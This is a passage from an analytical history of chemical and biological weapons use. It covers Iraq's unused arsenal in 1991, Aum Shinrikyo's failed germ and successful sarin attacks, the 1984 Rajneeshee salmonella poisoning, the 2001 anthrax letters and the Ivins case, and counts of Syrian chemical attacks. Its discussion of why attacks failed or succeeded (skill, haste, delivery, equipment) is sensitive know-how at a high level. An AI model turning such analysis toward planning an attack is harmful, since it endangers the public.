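Iraq also worked on biological weapons in the 1980s, although it had signed the 1972 convention against them. After the Gulf War its officials misled UN inspectors until General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and a former head of weapons production, defected in 1995. The government then admitted to a large programme at six main sites. *History of Biological Weapons* (Martin, Christopher and Eitzen) gives the number of weapons Iraq said it had filled.

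| Agent | Aircraft bombs | Missile warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin | 100 | 13 |
| Anthrax | 50 | 10 |
| Aflatoxin, a poison from mould | 16 | 2 |

More than two-thirds of these weapons held toxins rather than germs. Iraq deployed them before the war but did not use them. It later claimed to have destroyed them immediately after the war but could not prove it, and it continued secret research for another four years. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq abandoned the military programme in 1995 and 1996 because discovery would have prolonged UN sanctions. Saddam left it unclear whether Iraq still had such weapons in order to deter Iran. Iraq's intelligence service continued to study toxins for assassinations and reportedly killed people in experiments until 1994.

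Iraq did not fire chemical weapons at the American-led coalition in 1991 either. Honeyman and colleagues nevertheless list 700,000 injuries for that war, about the number of Americans who served in the Gulf, and name Iraq as the responsible party. Many of those Americans later had unexplained illnesses, and one disputed theory is that traces of nerve agent caused them, released when the coalition destroyed Iraqi stocks. The 700,000 should not be counted as victims of an Iraqi attack, but they make up a third of all the injuries in the review, which covers 12,000 years.

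### Why Iraq held back in 1991

Christopher et al. wrote in 1997 that Saddam's reasons for not using biological weapons were unknown. Western analysts most often suggested that he feared massive retaliation. Other explanations were that the weapons might not have worked, since Iraq had barely tested them, and that they would have endangered Iraqi troops, who lacked protective training and equipment.

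The unused chemical weapons help distinguish between these explanations. Iraq still had about 28,500 filled chemical munitions in January 1991. Its army had years of experience with such weapons, so doubts about untested germ bombs cannot explain why it didn't use the chemical ones. The main difference from the 1980s was the enemy: Iran could barely retaliate in kind and the Kurds could not retaliate at all, while the United States had nuclear weapons. Japan had made a similar distinction between China and the United States in the Second World War.

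But the coalition was also a harder target. Its troops had masks and protective suits, and the United States had vaccinated about 150,000 of them against anthrax and stocked 30 million doses of an antibiotic. Coalition forces destroyed about 5,500 of Iraq's chemical munitions, and the ground war lasted only four days. Iraqi commanders therefore had less to gain from an attack and little time to carry one out.

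In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam warning of severe consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq burned the oil fields anyway but did not use the weapons. Saddam may have thought that the United States would punish a gas attack much more harshly than the fires, or he may have seen too little benefit in using the weapons.

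Saddam may also have held these weapons back in case his own survival was at stake. The Iraq Survey Group found that he thought such weapons had saved his government several times. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but did not march on Baghdad, so the war never tested whether he would have used them to save himself.

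## Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that spent five years trying to kill large numbers of people with germs and poisons. Its nerve agents killed 22 or 23 people, nearly all of them in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, while its germs killed nobody. Because Aum was rich, employed trained scientists and attracted little police attention, people who study terrorism, and lately some who study AI, treat it as the main test of what a non-state actor can do with such weapons, but they disagree about what it shows.

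### A yoga school that turned to killing

Asahara Shoko, a partly blind acupuncturist born Matsumoto Chizuo, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He taught that materialism was filling the world with bad karma and could bring catastrophe by the end of the century. According to the online magazine Fair Observer, he at first believed that Aum could prevent this by training enough spiritual masters. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, he later taught that the disaster was certain and that only members would survive it, and finally that Aum should bring it about.

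Aum grew from about 4,000 members in 1989 to about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with perhaps three times as many in Russia. A 1995 statement by US Senate staff put its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000 and its assets at more than $1 billion. The asset figure may be too high, but Aum held about two dozen properties in Japan, bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union and spent millions of dollars on its weapons. The money came from followers' donations, yoga classes and health food businesses, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

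Asahara surrounded himself with doctors and scientists from leading universities, most of them young. Aum's large membership is a poor guide to how many people knowingly worked on the weapons. Only about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the killings, and others staffed the production buildings, often without knowing what the buildings were for.

Aum's violence began after a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual in late 1988. Asahara feared drawing official attention and had members burn the body in secret. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave the group early the next year, members killed him. In November 1989 they murdered Sakamoto Tsutsumi, a lawyer who represented the families of members, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Asahara justified such killings with a doctrine that death at Aum's hands could spare a person from worse karma. Each crime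 tied the inner circle more closely to Asahara, since anyone who left risked prison.

The police found an Aum badge in the Sakamoto home but did not solve the case until 1995. They were cautious partly because Tokyo's government had recognised Aum as a religious corporation in August 1989. This status brought tax advantages and considerable protection from official interference. Japan valued that protection because its pre-war governments had persecuted religious groups. Japanese specialists told the Senate staff that the authorities' inaction had convinced Aum's leaders that they could act without being punished.

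### Germ attacks that nobody noticed

In February 1990 Asahara and other members stood for parliament. Aum spent millions of dollars on the campaign and won very few votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation led Aum to try to start the apocalypse rather than just prepare for it. Asahara ordered his followers to produce botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. Within months they were spraying a liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice.

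The liquid was probably harmless. It had no effect on mice in Aum's tests, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not become ill.

That autumn the police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase, not knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which delayed the programme by more than a year.

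Aum started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. In 1993 members sprayed a liquid from the roof of an Aum building in a residential part of Tokyo, and later from a truck. Neighbours complained of a foul smell, and some birds and pets reportedly died. The police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack two years later. The samples contained a strain used in animal vaccines, which does not normally make people ill. In the same year Aum went back to botulinum toxin and used it against individuals and a subway station, again without effect.

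Tucker's *Toxic Terror* counts ten failed attempts by Aum to use anthrax or botulinum toxin between 1990 and 1995. It also repeats a newspaper report that some members, perhaps including Asahara, caught Q fever, a bacterial disease, from their own laboratory. If the report is true, Aum's germs harmed only its own members. Asahara concluded from the failures that American officials had exaggerated the danger of germ weapons to trick groups like Aum into wasting their time.

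### Matsumoto and the assassinations

Aum had been developing chemical weapons as well as biological ones, and the chemical weapons worked. On the night of 27 June 1994, members released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan where Aum was fighting a lawsuit over land. They were targeting the judges who would decide the case, but the gas spread through the neighbourhood. It killed seven people within days and injured more than 140. An eighth victim died in 2008, after 14 years in a coma.

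The police first suspected the eighth victim's husband, a local man who had called the emergency services, although police in Kanagawa, near Tokyo, already had a better lead. In April 1994, lawyers representing people harmed by Aum had given the Kanagawa police a report of Asahara's sermons about sarin, but the police did not put the group under surveillance.

Aum also used nerve agents against individuals it saw as enemies. In December 1994 members used the nerve agent VX to kill Hamaguchi Tadahito, an Osaka office worker whom Asahara mistakenly took for a police spy. In January 1995 they attacked Nagaoka Hiroyuki, who led an association of members' families, but he survived. Bleek wrongly writes that all of Aum's nerve agent attacks on individuals failed.

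ABC News counts 27 people killed in all of Aum's crimes. A count of chemical and biological harm should exclude the victims Aum murdered without nerve agent, such as the Sakamoto family.

### The Tokyo subway

On 1 January 1995 the Yomiuri Shimbun reported that investigators had found traces linked to sarin near an Aum compound at the foot of Mount Fuji. Aum hurriedly destroyed most of its stock. By March the police were preparing to search its buildings. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025) reports that Kakimi Takashi, then head of the National Police Agency's criminal affairs bureau, said the searches could have begun on 22 March. Asahara learned that a raid was near and decided to attack first.

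At the height of rush hour on 20 March, five members boarded trains on three lines that meet at Kasumigaseki, the district where the police agency and most ministries are based. They punctured plastic bags of sarin with sharpened umbrella tips and got off.

The police went ahead with the raids on 22 March anyway and made hundreds of arrests. They caught Asahara on 16 May, and between 80 and 90 per cent of members left the group, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Some members still at large tried another attack on 5 May, leaving a device meant to release cyanide gas in a toilet at Shinjuku, one of Tokyo's busiest stations, but it killed nobody.

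### How many people the subway attack hurt

Most accounts give 13 deaths in Tokyo, though some early ones give 12. The World's *30 years since Japan's worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025) gives 14, including a woman who was left severely brain-damaged by the gas and died in 2020.

The number of injured is much less certain. Tucker reports more than a thousand, while The Star's *Japan marks 30 years since Tokyo subway sarin attack* (2025) gives more than 5,800. The higher figures count people who went to hospital. Ahmed (2025), in an anniversary article for an Indian defence institute, is more careful than most and says that more than 5,000 people sought medical care.

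In the figures that medical writers usually cite, doctors classed 17 of these people as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderate. The total of 1,038 fits Tucker's number. Most of the others had no clear sign of nerve agent poisoning. They had been on or near the subway that morning and had heard on the news that an invisible poison was killing commuters. Fear can cause nausea and breathlessness, so many could not have known whether the gas had reached them.

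The smaller number probably misses some real injuries. A light dose of sarin may only blur vision for a few days, and doctors treating thousands of people could easily have missed such cases. Others with mild symptoms may have gone to work or gone home. The number poisoned was therefore probably somewhat above 1,000 and well below 5,800. Either figure makes the attack a mass-casualty event, but the choice between them changes the non-state injury total more than most other decisions.

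### Why the weapons fell short

Until 2011 nobody outside the police and courts had questioned Aum's leaders closely about the biological weapons programme. Prosecutors had concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had killed people. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) filled part of this gap by interviewing and writing to former leaders, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo*, their study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute.

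These accounts have limits. The interviews took place more than 15 years after the events, and Murai Hideo, the leader at the centre of the weapons work, could not be interviewed because he had been stabbed to death in April 1995. Little can be added to the accounts now, because Japan executed Asahara and 12 others in July 2018. But police samples from 1993 support what the former members said about the anthrax, and few of them had much to gain by exaggerating their own incompetence.

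Danzig attributes the gap between the two programmes to practical skill. A trained chemist can often work from published knowledge, whereas growing bacteria takes skill learned through practice. Endo Seiichi, who led the biological work, had studied viruses rather than bacteria, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Another senior member was a medical doctor, so Aum had educated people but none with the right experience.

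Secrecy made it harder to find such a person. Aum avoided ordinary suppliers because the police might trace a purchase, and it could not ask outside experts for advice without telling them what it was doing. In autumn 1994 it tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers. Senior members kept the work to themselves and even drove the spray trucks.

Under the same arrangement, leaders often exaggerated the progress of their own projects to win favour, so Asahara had no reliable way of learning that the germs were harmless. His enthusiasms also led members to go to Serbia to look for plans for an earthquake machine in Nikola Tesla's papers, and led Aum to buy land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium. Bleek notes that Aum showed a short attention span and a disregard for technical problems in its arms buying as well as its germ work.

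Haste explains more of what happened on the subway. An accident in the summer of 1994 had shut down Aum's main sarin plant, and the newspaper report in January led members to destroy most of what they had. When Asahara decided to attack before the raids, the chemists had to make a new batch, which they did the day before the attack. Tucker describes the sarin as poor in quality and the method of release as crude.

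### Whether Aum shows that such attacks are hard

Many writers conclude from this history that the barrier to a large chemical or biological attack is high. Tucker, writing a few years after the attack, argued that only a small share of terrorist groups could have the skill for one, and that a bomb would probably have killed more people in Tokyo. In April 1995, a month after the attack, a truck bomb that two men had built killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, about seven times as many as all Aum's nerve agents killed. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, also stresses that Aum failed with germs despite its money and dedicated staff.

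Other writers believe Aum came close and that correctable mistakes stopped it. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, an article from 1996, estimated that the Tokyo attack could have caused tens of thousands of casualties if the sarin had been better and the method of release less crude. Tucker, who also wrote that article, lowered the estimate to thousands in *Toxic Terror*. The two readings share most of their facts but differ over how easily another group could avoid Aum's errors.

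For germ weapons, the evidence favours the first reading. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. Aum probably never had a germ or toxin that could hurt anyone. Even if it had, it would have struggled to produce the agent, its members would almost certainly have infected themselves, and its equipment would have spread little of the agent. One member recalled a pump that "spouted like a whale". Aum did not solve any of these problems in three years of repeated attempts.

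The second reading fits the chemical attacks better. Aum made working nerve agents and killed people with them three times. Its later difficulties came largely from police and press pressure, which a luckier or more careful group might have escaped. Danzig told reporters that the interesting point was how often Aum came back to these weapons after failing. According to the summary in Fox News' *Study*, terrorists need time for trial and error, and Aum had years of it because the police were, in the study's words, "remarkably lax".

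The larger estimates of the harm Aum could have done are doubtful. At Matsumoto the attackers had months to prepare and were not rushing to act before a police raid, and they killed eight people, though they were targeting a few judges on a quiet street rather than packed trains. Tens of thousands of casualties in Tokyo would have exceeded even the toll of the Iraqi attack on Halabja. A better prepared subway attack could well have killed dozens or hundreds, but a far higher toll would have required Aum to do much better than the Iraqi government, which had years of practice.

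It is also unclear how far another group could avoid Aum's mistakes. Some were bad luck, such as the choice of Endo to run the germ programme. Others came from the traits that made Aum want to kill strangers. Asahara's followers obeyed orders to murder because they believed in his prophecies, and such believers are unlikely to tell their leader that a project has failed. Another cult would probably have some of the same trouble. A group with less fanatical leadership might avoid it, but would also be less likely to want an apocalypse.

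The role of the police can support either side of the argument. Aum failed with biological weapons although hardly anyone was trying to stop it, and few groups today could expect five years with so little interference. On the other hand, Danzig's study finds that the few times the police did act, or seemed about to, led Aum to shelve its programmes on several occasions. Better policing might have ended the programme in 1990, in 1993 when the samples were left untested, or after Matsumoto.

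Articles published for the thirtieth anniversary in 2025 have added more to this part of the story than to the technical one. Kakimi told The Asahi Shimbun that he felt responsible for the "indecision" that gave Aum the chance to attack. The Star's *30 years after the sarin attack* (2025) notes that Aum had expanded without society noticing, and that Japan created specialised police units for such attacks only afterwards. Ahmed argues that governments should reassess the rules meant to keep chemical weapons from non-state actors. These accounts make Aum's long freedom to operate look like a policing failure that other countries could avoid, but they don't change the evidence on whether another group could make the weapons.

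### How much one cult can prove

After the subway attack, and again after the anthrax letters of 2001, American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause a mass-casualty event with such weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looked back on those forecasts about 25 years after Aum was active. No non-state attack since those forecasts has come near the predicted scale. This is consistent with a high barrier to such attacks, but also with few groups having tried, and attempts like Aum's have been rare.

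Bergen (2026) suggests that officials in George W. Bush's administration would have been more sceptical of a large al-Qaeda attack with such weapons had they known Aum's history better. That inference is reasonable because al-Qaeda had neither Aum's laboratories nor its freedom from the police, but it is weaker as a general rule. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing the Threat of WMD Terrorism* says groups like Aum are too rare to be a reliable indicator of future attacks, yet it also cites Aum's failures as evidence that such attacks are difficult. If Aum was too unusual to predict what other groups will do, its failures are also limited evidence that other groups would fail.

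Danzig compared the risk from cults to Russian roulette. Most cults follow ideas that lead nowhere, but one capable group is enough to cause a disaster. On that view, Aum's ten failed germ attacks are little comfort. The argument is sound, but it gives no way to estimate how rare capable groups are. *Globally Aum* (Reader 2012) found that security services and policymakers still treated Aum as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and they had few other cases to choose from.

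## Two attacks in the United States: the 1984 Rajneeshee poisoning and the 2001 anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo released germs and toxins for years without making anyone outside the group ill, but two biological attacks in the United States caused disease. In 1984 followers of an Indian spiritual teacher contaminated restaurant food in an Oregon town and made 751 people ill, but no one died. In 2001 mailed letters containing anthrax spores, the hardy resting form of the bacterium, infected at least 22 people and killed five. The FBI concluded that an army scientist had sent the letters, but he died before prosecutors could charge him.

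### The commune and the county election

Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh moved from India to the United States in 1981. His followers, called Rajneeshees, bought a ranch of about 64,000 acres in north-central Oregon and built a town there, Rajneeshpuram, which grew to several thousand people. Rajneesh did not speak in public for most of this period, and his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, ran the commune.

The Rajneeshees soon quarrelled with their neighbours and with the state over whether they could build a city on farmland. Much depended on the three-member body that governed Wasco County, and two of its seats were up for election in November 1984. The commune had fewer eligible voters than the rest of the county, so Sheela and her aides bused in more than 2,000 homeless people from cities across the country, hoping to register them as voters, and planned to make people elsewhere in the county too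 ill to vote.

In August 1984 two members of the county's governing body visited the ranch and drank water that their hosts had contaminated with salmonella. Both fell ill, and one needed hospital treatment. In September commune members contaminated salad bars at restaurants in The Dalles, the county's largest town. This was a trial for a larger attack on election day, which the group never carried out. Officials made new voters prove their eligibility at hearings, the Rajneeshees withdrew their candidate, and suspicious residents turned out in large numbers. Leitenberg's *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* calls the episode a failed attempt to influence the election.

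### Why investigators blamed the kitchens

The standard medical account is a 1997 article by Thomas Török and colleagues in the Journal of the American Medical Association. They counted 751 people who fell ill in two waves between 9 September and 10 October 1984, of whom 45 went to hospital. Most had eaten or worked at one of ten restaurants. Eight of those ten had salad bars, compared with three of the town's 28 other restaurants.

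State health officials first concluded that food handlers with poor hygiene had spread the infection. This was reasonable, because infected kitchen workers cause many outbreaks and many restaurant employees in The Dalles were ill. But it did not explain how one strain had reached ten restaurants at about the same time. Török and colleagues found no shared supplier, food or water source, and no evidence that sick employees had started the outbreak. Poor refrigeration may have helped the bacteria grow but could not have introduced them.

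Some residents suspected the commune from the start, and in February 1985 James Weaver, a congressman from another part of Oregon, accused it in a House speech. Investigators obtained proof after the group's leaders fell out. Sheela and several aides left for Europe in September 1985, and Rajneesh then publicly accused them of poisoning people and other crimes. Former members confessed to investigators, who found a salmonella strain in the commune's laboratory that was indistinguishable from the outbreak strain. Sheela and Ma Anand Puja, the nurse who ran the commune's medical services, pleaded guilty in 1986, and each served less than three years in prison.

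If the Rajneeshee leaders had not quarrelled, the poisoning might still be recorded as a hygiene failure. Other small attacks may also have been mistaken for ordinary outbreaks, although a very deadly one would be harder to miss. Health officials were slow to publish a detailed account, partly because they feared it would encourage imitators. START's main database omits the case because its records begin in 1990.

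The count of 751 is one of the better-supported in the history of these weapons, because doctors recorded cases as they occurred and laboratories confirmed many of them. It is probably a little low, since Török and colleagues relied mostly on patients who sought care, and travellers who ate in The Dalles may have fallen ill elsewhere.

### What the salad bars show about capability

The Rajneeshees injured hundreds of people with a small medical laboratory and perhaps a dozen conspirators. Aum had far more money and better-trained staff, but its germs failed completely. The main difference was the groups' aims. Sheela's group wanted people to stay at home on one day, so an agent that causes diarrhoea and seldom kills was enough. Aum wanted to kill large numbers of people, which required much more skill.

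The Rajneeshee case is therefore strong evidence that a group with modest means can make many people ill, but only weak evidence that it could kill many. Tucker calls the method crude and inherently limited because it could reach only people who ate the contaminated food. Nothing suggests that the conspirators tried and failed to kill on a large scale.

The Rajneeshee conspirators were non-state actors, even though some of them held local office in Rajneeshpuram, an incorporated city with a mayor and a police force. They acted in secret for a private organisation and had no legal authority for the attack.

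### The letters of September and October 2001

The first anthrax letters were postmarked 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, and the later ones were postmarked 9 October. Investigators recovered four letters, addressed to the news anchor Tom Brokaw, the New York Post, and Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. At least one more probably reached a tabloid publisher in Florida, where there was an outbreak but no envelope was found. The letters praised Allah and threatened America and Israel, and the two to the senators included the words "We have this anthrax".

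Nobody recognised the attack for more than two weeks. Doctors mistook the first skin infections for spider bites and other minor conditions, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). On 4 October officials announced that Robert Stevens, a photo editor at the Florida publisher, had inhaled anthrax, and he died the next day. Thomas Morris and Joseph Curseen, who worked at the Brentwood postal centre in Washington, died later that month. Brentwood stayed open until the day Morris died, six days after an aide opened the letter to Daschle. Kathy Nguyen, a hospital worker in New York, and Ottilie Lundgren, a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, also died, although neither appears to have been a target.

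Eleven of the 22 known victims had the inhaled form of anthrax, and five of them died. The other eleven had the skin form, and all survived. Another 31 people tested positive for exposure, and about 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution.

The response was out of proportion to the number of victims. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and investigators detected them in seven of the 26 buildings they tested on Capitol Hill. Brentwood did not reopen until December 2003, and the centre in New Jersey that had processed the letters stayed closed until March 2005. The government spent $27 million from one fund on cleaning the Capitol Hill buildings, and an FBI document put the total damage above $1 billion. Agencies also tested 286 postal facilities. According to *Anthrax Detection*, most results were negative, but the sampling method provided no measure of confidence that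 those buildings were clean.

Preparing for future attacks cost even more. By Leitenberg's count, the US government set aside $64 billion for defence against biological weapons between the 2001 letters and 2009. He compares that sum with the five deaths from bioterrorism in the country's history and argues that officials had exaggerated the threat. However, part of the money paid for preparation against attacks by states, a threat that a count of deaths from terrorism does not measure.

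### The wrong suspect

The FBI investigated the letters for almost seven years. Its agents, working with postal inspectors, conducted more than 10,000 interviews and made preliminary checks on 1,040 people. They looked for links to a foreign government or al-Qaeda and, according to the Department of Justice, found none.

Public attention settled on Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland until 1999. Eight people had given the FBI his name within four months. Hatfill had given presentations that described an attack by letter, and had refilled an antibiotic prescription two days before each mailing. Investigators eventually found that such presentations were common in biodefence training and that a persistent infection explained the refills. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms that held the anthrax batch that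 the investigation came to focus on. In 2008 the government agreed to pay him about $5.8 million to settle a lawsuit.

### The case against Bruce Ivins

Within weeks, scientists identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which researchers had found in nature only once, in a dead Texas cow in 1981. Investigators knew of only 15 American and three foreign laboratories that had held it before the attacks. When technicians grew spores from the letters, a few colonies looked different from the rest. Geneticists traced the differences to particular mutations, which investigators used to narrow the search.

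FBI contractors then built tests for four of these mutations and ran them on 1,059 samples that the bureau had collected from laboratories. Eight samples contained all four. Investigators used records to trace all eight to one flask, labelled RMR-1029, at the army institute. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked there for 27 years and helped develop anthrax vaccines, had created the batch in the flask in 1997 and looked after it.

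The rest of the case against Ivins was circumstantial. He had been alone in the laboratory at night and at weekends shortly before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he gave investigators no convincing reason. His vaccine programme was in trouble before the attacks and revived after them. He had a habit of driving long distances to post packages under false names. The attacker mailed the letters from a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, near an office of a college sorority that had obsessed Ivins for decades. Post offices in and around his home town had sold envelopes from the same batch as those used in the attacks.

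Ivins took an overdose and died on 29 July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. In February 2010 the government closed the case and declared that he had acted alone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Science in anthrax letter case comes under attack*, the FBI official who led the inquiry had worried that the lack of a trial would feed suspicion.

### What the scientific reviews found

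The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to examine its methods. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It accepted that the letters contained the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered it, but found the link to the flask less conclusive than the government had stated. The mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the investigators had not properly explored.

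The Associated Press (2011) reported that the committee's chair, Alice Gast, said the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated". The committee had no mandate to judge Ivins's guilt or to weigh the rest of the investigation. The Department of Justice replied in *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* that the whole investigation, not science alone, had decided the case. That is a fair answer on guilt, but it does not excuse the department's earlier statement that the science had "conclusively" identified the source.

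The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later checked the genetic tests. GAO reported in *Anthrax* (2014) that the tests generally worked but that the FBI had not measured their uncertainty. GAO also compared samples from laboratories that had received material directly from the army institute with samples from laboratories that had no such connection.

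| Mutation | Positive samples, direct connection | Positive samples, no connection |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4.3% | 0% |
| A3 | 2.7% | 0% |
| D | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| E | 3.0% | 0% |

Mutation D was just as common in unconnected laboratories, so it probably arises on its own and is weak evidence of origin. The other three never appeared among the 119 unconnected samples, which supports the FBI's theory, although 119 samples are too few to rule out a rare coincidence. The auditors also identified 16 more samples that had at least a 1 per cent chance of coming from a stock with all four mutations. One of the 16 had no connection to the flask, and its chance ranged from zero to 19 per cent, depending on how the auditors treated unclear results.

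The sample collection had gaps. The FBI obtained 29 per cent of the samples only by searching three laboratories that had failed to submit everything they held. The National Research Council committee criticised the instructions to laboratories as too vague to produce comparable samples.

### The other doubts

One dispute concerns a sample that Ivins gave the FBI in April 2002. It contained none of the four tell-tale variants, although investigators later found them all in his flask. The lead prosecutor, Rachel Lieber, told ProPublica that submitting a false sample was "the ultimate act of deception". But the GAO audit describes a similar mismatch in another scientist's material, where one sample tested negative for every variant and a second sample of the same stock tested positive for them all. That scientist, whom the auditors interviewed years after Ivins's death, admitted ignoring the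 FBI's instructions, although an investigator had been present. Carelessness could therefore produce a negative sample, so the one Ivins submitted is weaker evidence of guilt than Lieber suggested.

The time and skill needed to prepare the spores are also disputed. Prosecutors argued that the spores' purity showed considerable expertise and that Ivins was one of very few people who had it. The National Research Council committee found no scientific basis for estimating the skill needed, and said the work could have taken from a few days to several months. If it took months, Ivins could not have done it in a few late nights before each mailing.

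*New Documents Cast Doubt on Federal Anthrax Case* (Wiser, Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) reported that a Justice Department court filing in July 2011 had called a key part of the case into question. The filing, in a lawsuit brought by Stevens's family, said that Ivins's laboratory lacked equipment needed to make the powder. Government lawyers retracted the statements the next day, according to an update to the story. The government later settled the lawsuit for $2.5 million.

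WMD Junction's *New Questions About the FBI’s Anthrax Case* points out that the argument about equipment matters beyond this case. If the attacker needed a specialised laboratory, few people could have carried out the attack, and the case against Ivins is stronger. If simpler equipment was enough, there were more possible culprits, and terrorists could more easily do the same.

A court-authorised panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, studied Ivins's sealed medical records and gave prosecutors their strongest outside support. Its 2011 report concluded that he had carried out the attacks for revenge, for recognition and to rescue his research, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. But the panel's leader was a longtime FBI consultant, and the Arizona Daily Star noted that nobody had found forensic evidence placing Ivins at the mailbox. The medical records help explain why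 someone like Ivins might have carried out the attacks, but they cannot prove that he did. Hatfill's treatment shows how easily odd behaviour can be mistaken for a sign of guilt.

Ivins is still the most likely culprit. The genetic evidence points to his flask, the mailbox and the late nights fit him unusually well, and nobody has publicly identified a better suspect. ProPublica, PBS and the McClatchy newspapers jointly re-examined the case and disputed parts of the evidence, but they left much of the case unchallenged, including the finding about the mailbox. Members of the National Research Council committee said newer tests could strengthen the match or point to someone else, but ProPublica reported in 2011 that federal investigators had shown no interest in them.

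### How to classify an insider

If the official finding is right, the attacker was an individual acting without government orders, but the material and much of the skill came from a state defence laboratory. The letters are therefore a non-state attack when classified by intent. Counting them as a state attack instead would hardly change the totals, because they harmed so few people.

The state arguably bears some responsibility because the army gave Ivins the means and failed to notice the danger. The psychiatric panel found that his decades of mental illness should have disqualified him from a security clearance and from work with dangerous germs (Reynolds, 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*). According to CBS News, the army did not withdraw his access to the Ames strain until November 2007, six years after the attacks. But this was negligence, and the government did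 not decide to attack anyone. Counting the letters as a state attack would put them in the same class as Halabja, where a government chose its victims.

The classification matters more when people use the case to judge what terrorists can do. Leitenberg calls the letters an outlier, almost certainly the work of a fully trained American scientist with access to dangerous strains and good working conditions. Al-Qaeda tried to develop anthrax in Afghanistan in the years before the letters but, by his account, never obtained a strain that could cause disease. Listing both cases under "non-state" without explanation would make terrorist groups look more capable than they have been.

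It is also more certain that the sender was an insider than that the sender was Ivins. Even if someone else sent the letters, the Ames strain almost certainly came from one of a small number of laboratories, so the sender probably had lawful access to it or help from someone who did. The main reason for doubt is that tests at an overseas site linked to a terrorist group's suspected anthrax programme had given inconsistent signs of Ames DNA, though no living bacteria. The National Research Council committee learned of these tests only at the end of its work and wanted a fuller review, including of the classified documents. If the group did have the strain, outsiders had obtained it without a laboratory job, but inconsistent traces are poor evidence that the group had it.

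After the FBI named Ivins, many new proposals and policies aimed to identify dangerous employees before they acted, according to the National Academies' *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability*. Leitenberg argues that the government's wider response worked against this aim, because expanding biodefence research increased the potential for biological weapons to spread.

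## Chemical attacks by governments and armed groups since 2003

In the Syrian civil war, which began in 2011, the government and an armed group both used chemical weapons in the same years, allowing an unusually direct comparison. The government carried out about 98 per cent of the attacks that researchers have confirmed. Insurgents in neighbouring Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, and since 2022 Russia and Sudan have been accused of using chemicals in their own wars.

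### Two counts of the Syrian attacks

Honeyman and colleagues count 222 confirmed chemical attacks in Syria between March 2011 and November 2023. They attribute 217 to the government of Bashar al-Assad and five to the Islamic State, a jihadist group that at its height ruled much of eastern Syria and northern Iraq. They take their toll of at least 1,514 deaths and 11,200 injuries from the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group. The Network attributes all of the deaths to the government and 132 of the injuries to the Islamic State.

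The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a research institute in Berlin, found more attacks. Its study *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) accepted 336 of 498 reports of chemical attacks in Syria from December 2012 to April 2018. The Syrian government carried out 328 of those attacks and the Islamic State eight, according to EA WorldView. An update, *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2020), accepted 349 of 519 reports and dated the last reported attack to May 2019.

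The gap between 222 and 336 may come mostly from different standards of evidence. GPPi required at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones, and 124 of the 336 attacks it counted met only that minimum. Without them, its count falls to 212. The government's share is about 98 per cent in both counts.

The counts are not fully independent, because the Network also supplied GPPi with evidence. GPPi relied heavily on doctors, rescue workers and activists in opposition areas, so it could more easily have missed attacks on government-held towns or inside Islamic State territory. But it would have to have missed more than 300 attacks by armed groups for their total to match the government's.

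Official investigators have examined far fewer cases. By early 2024 the OPCW and an earlier joint OPCW-UN team had attributed nine attacks to the Syrian government and three to the Islamic State. The government's share is lower here because investigators chose cases with enough evidence to test rather than a representative sample. Neither team blamed any other insurgent group, although Assad's government and Russia often did. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint team's mandate in November 2017, and the OPCW set up its own team to identify attackers in 2018.

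### The Ghouta attack

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin landed in Eastern Ghouta and Moadamiya, opposition-held areas outside Damascus. UN inspectors were already in the capital to investigate earlier allegations. They confirmed within weeks that the rockets had contained sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker.

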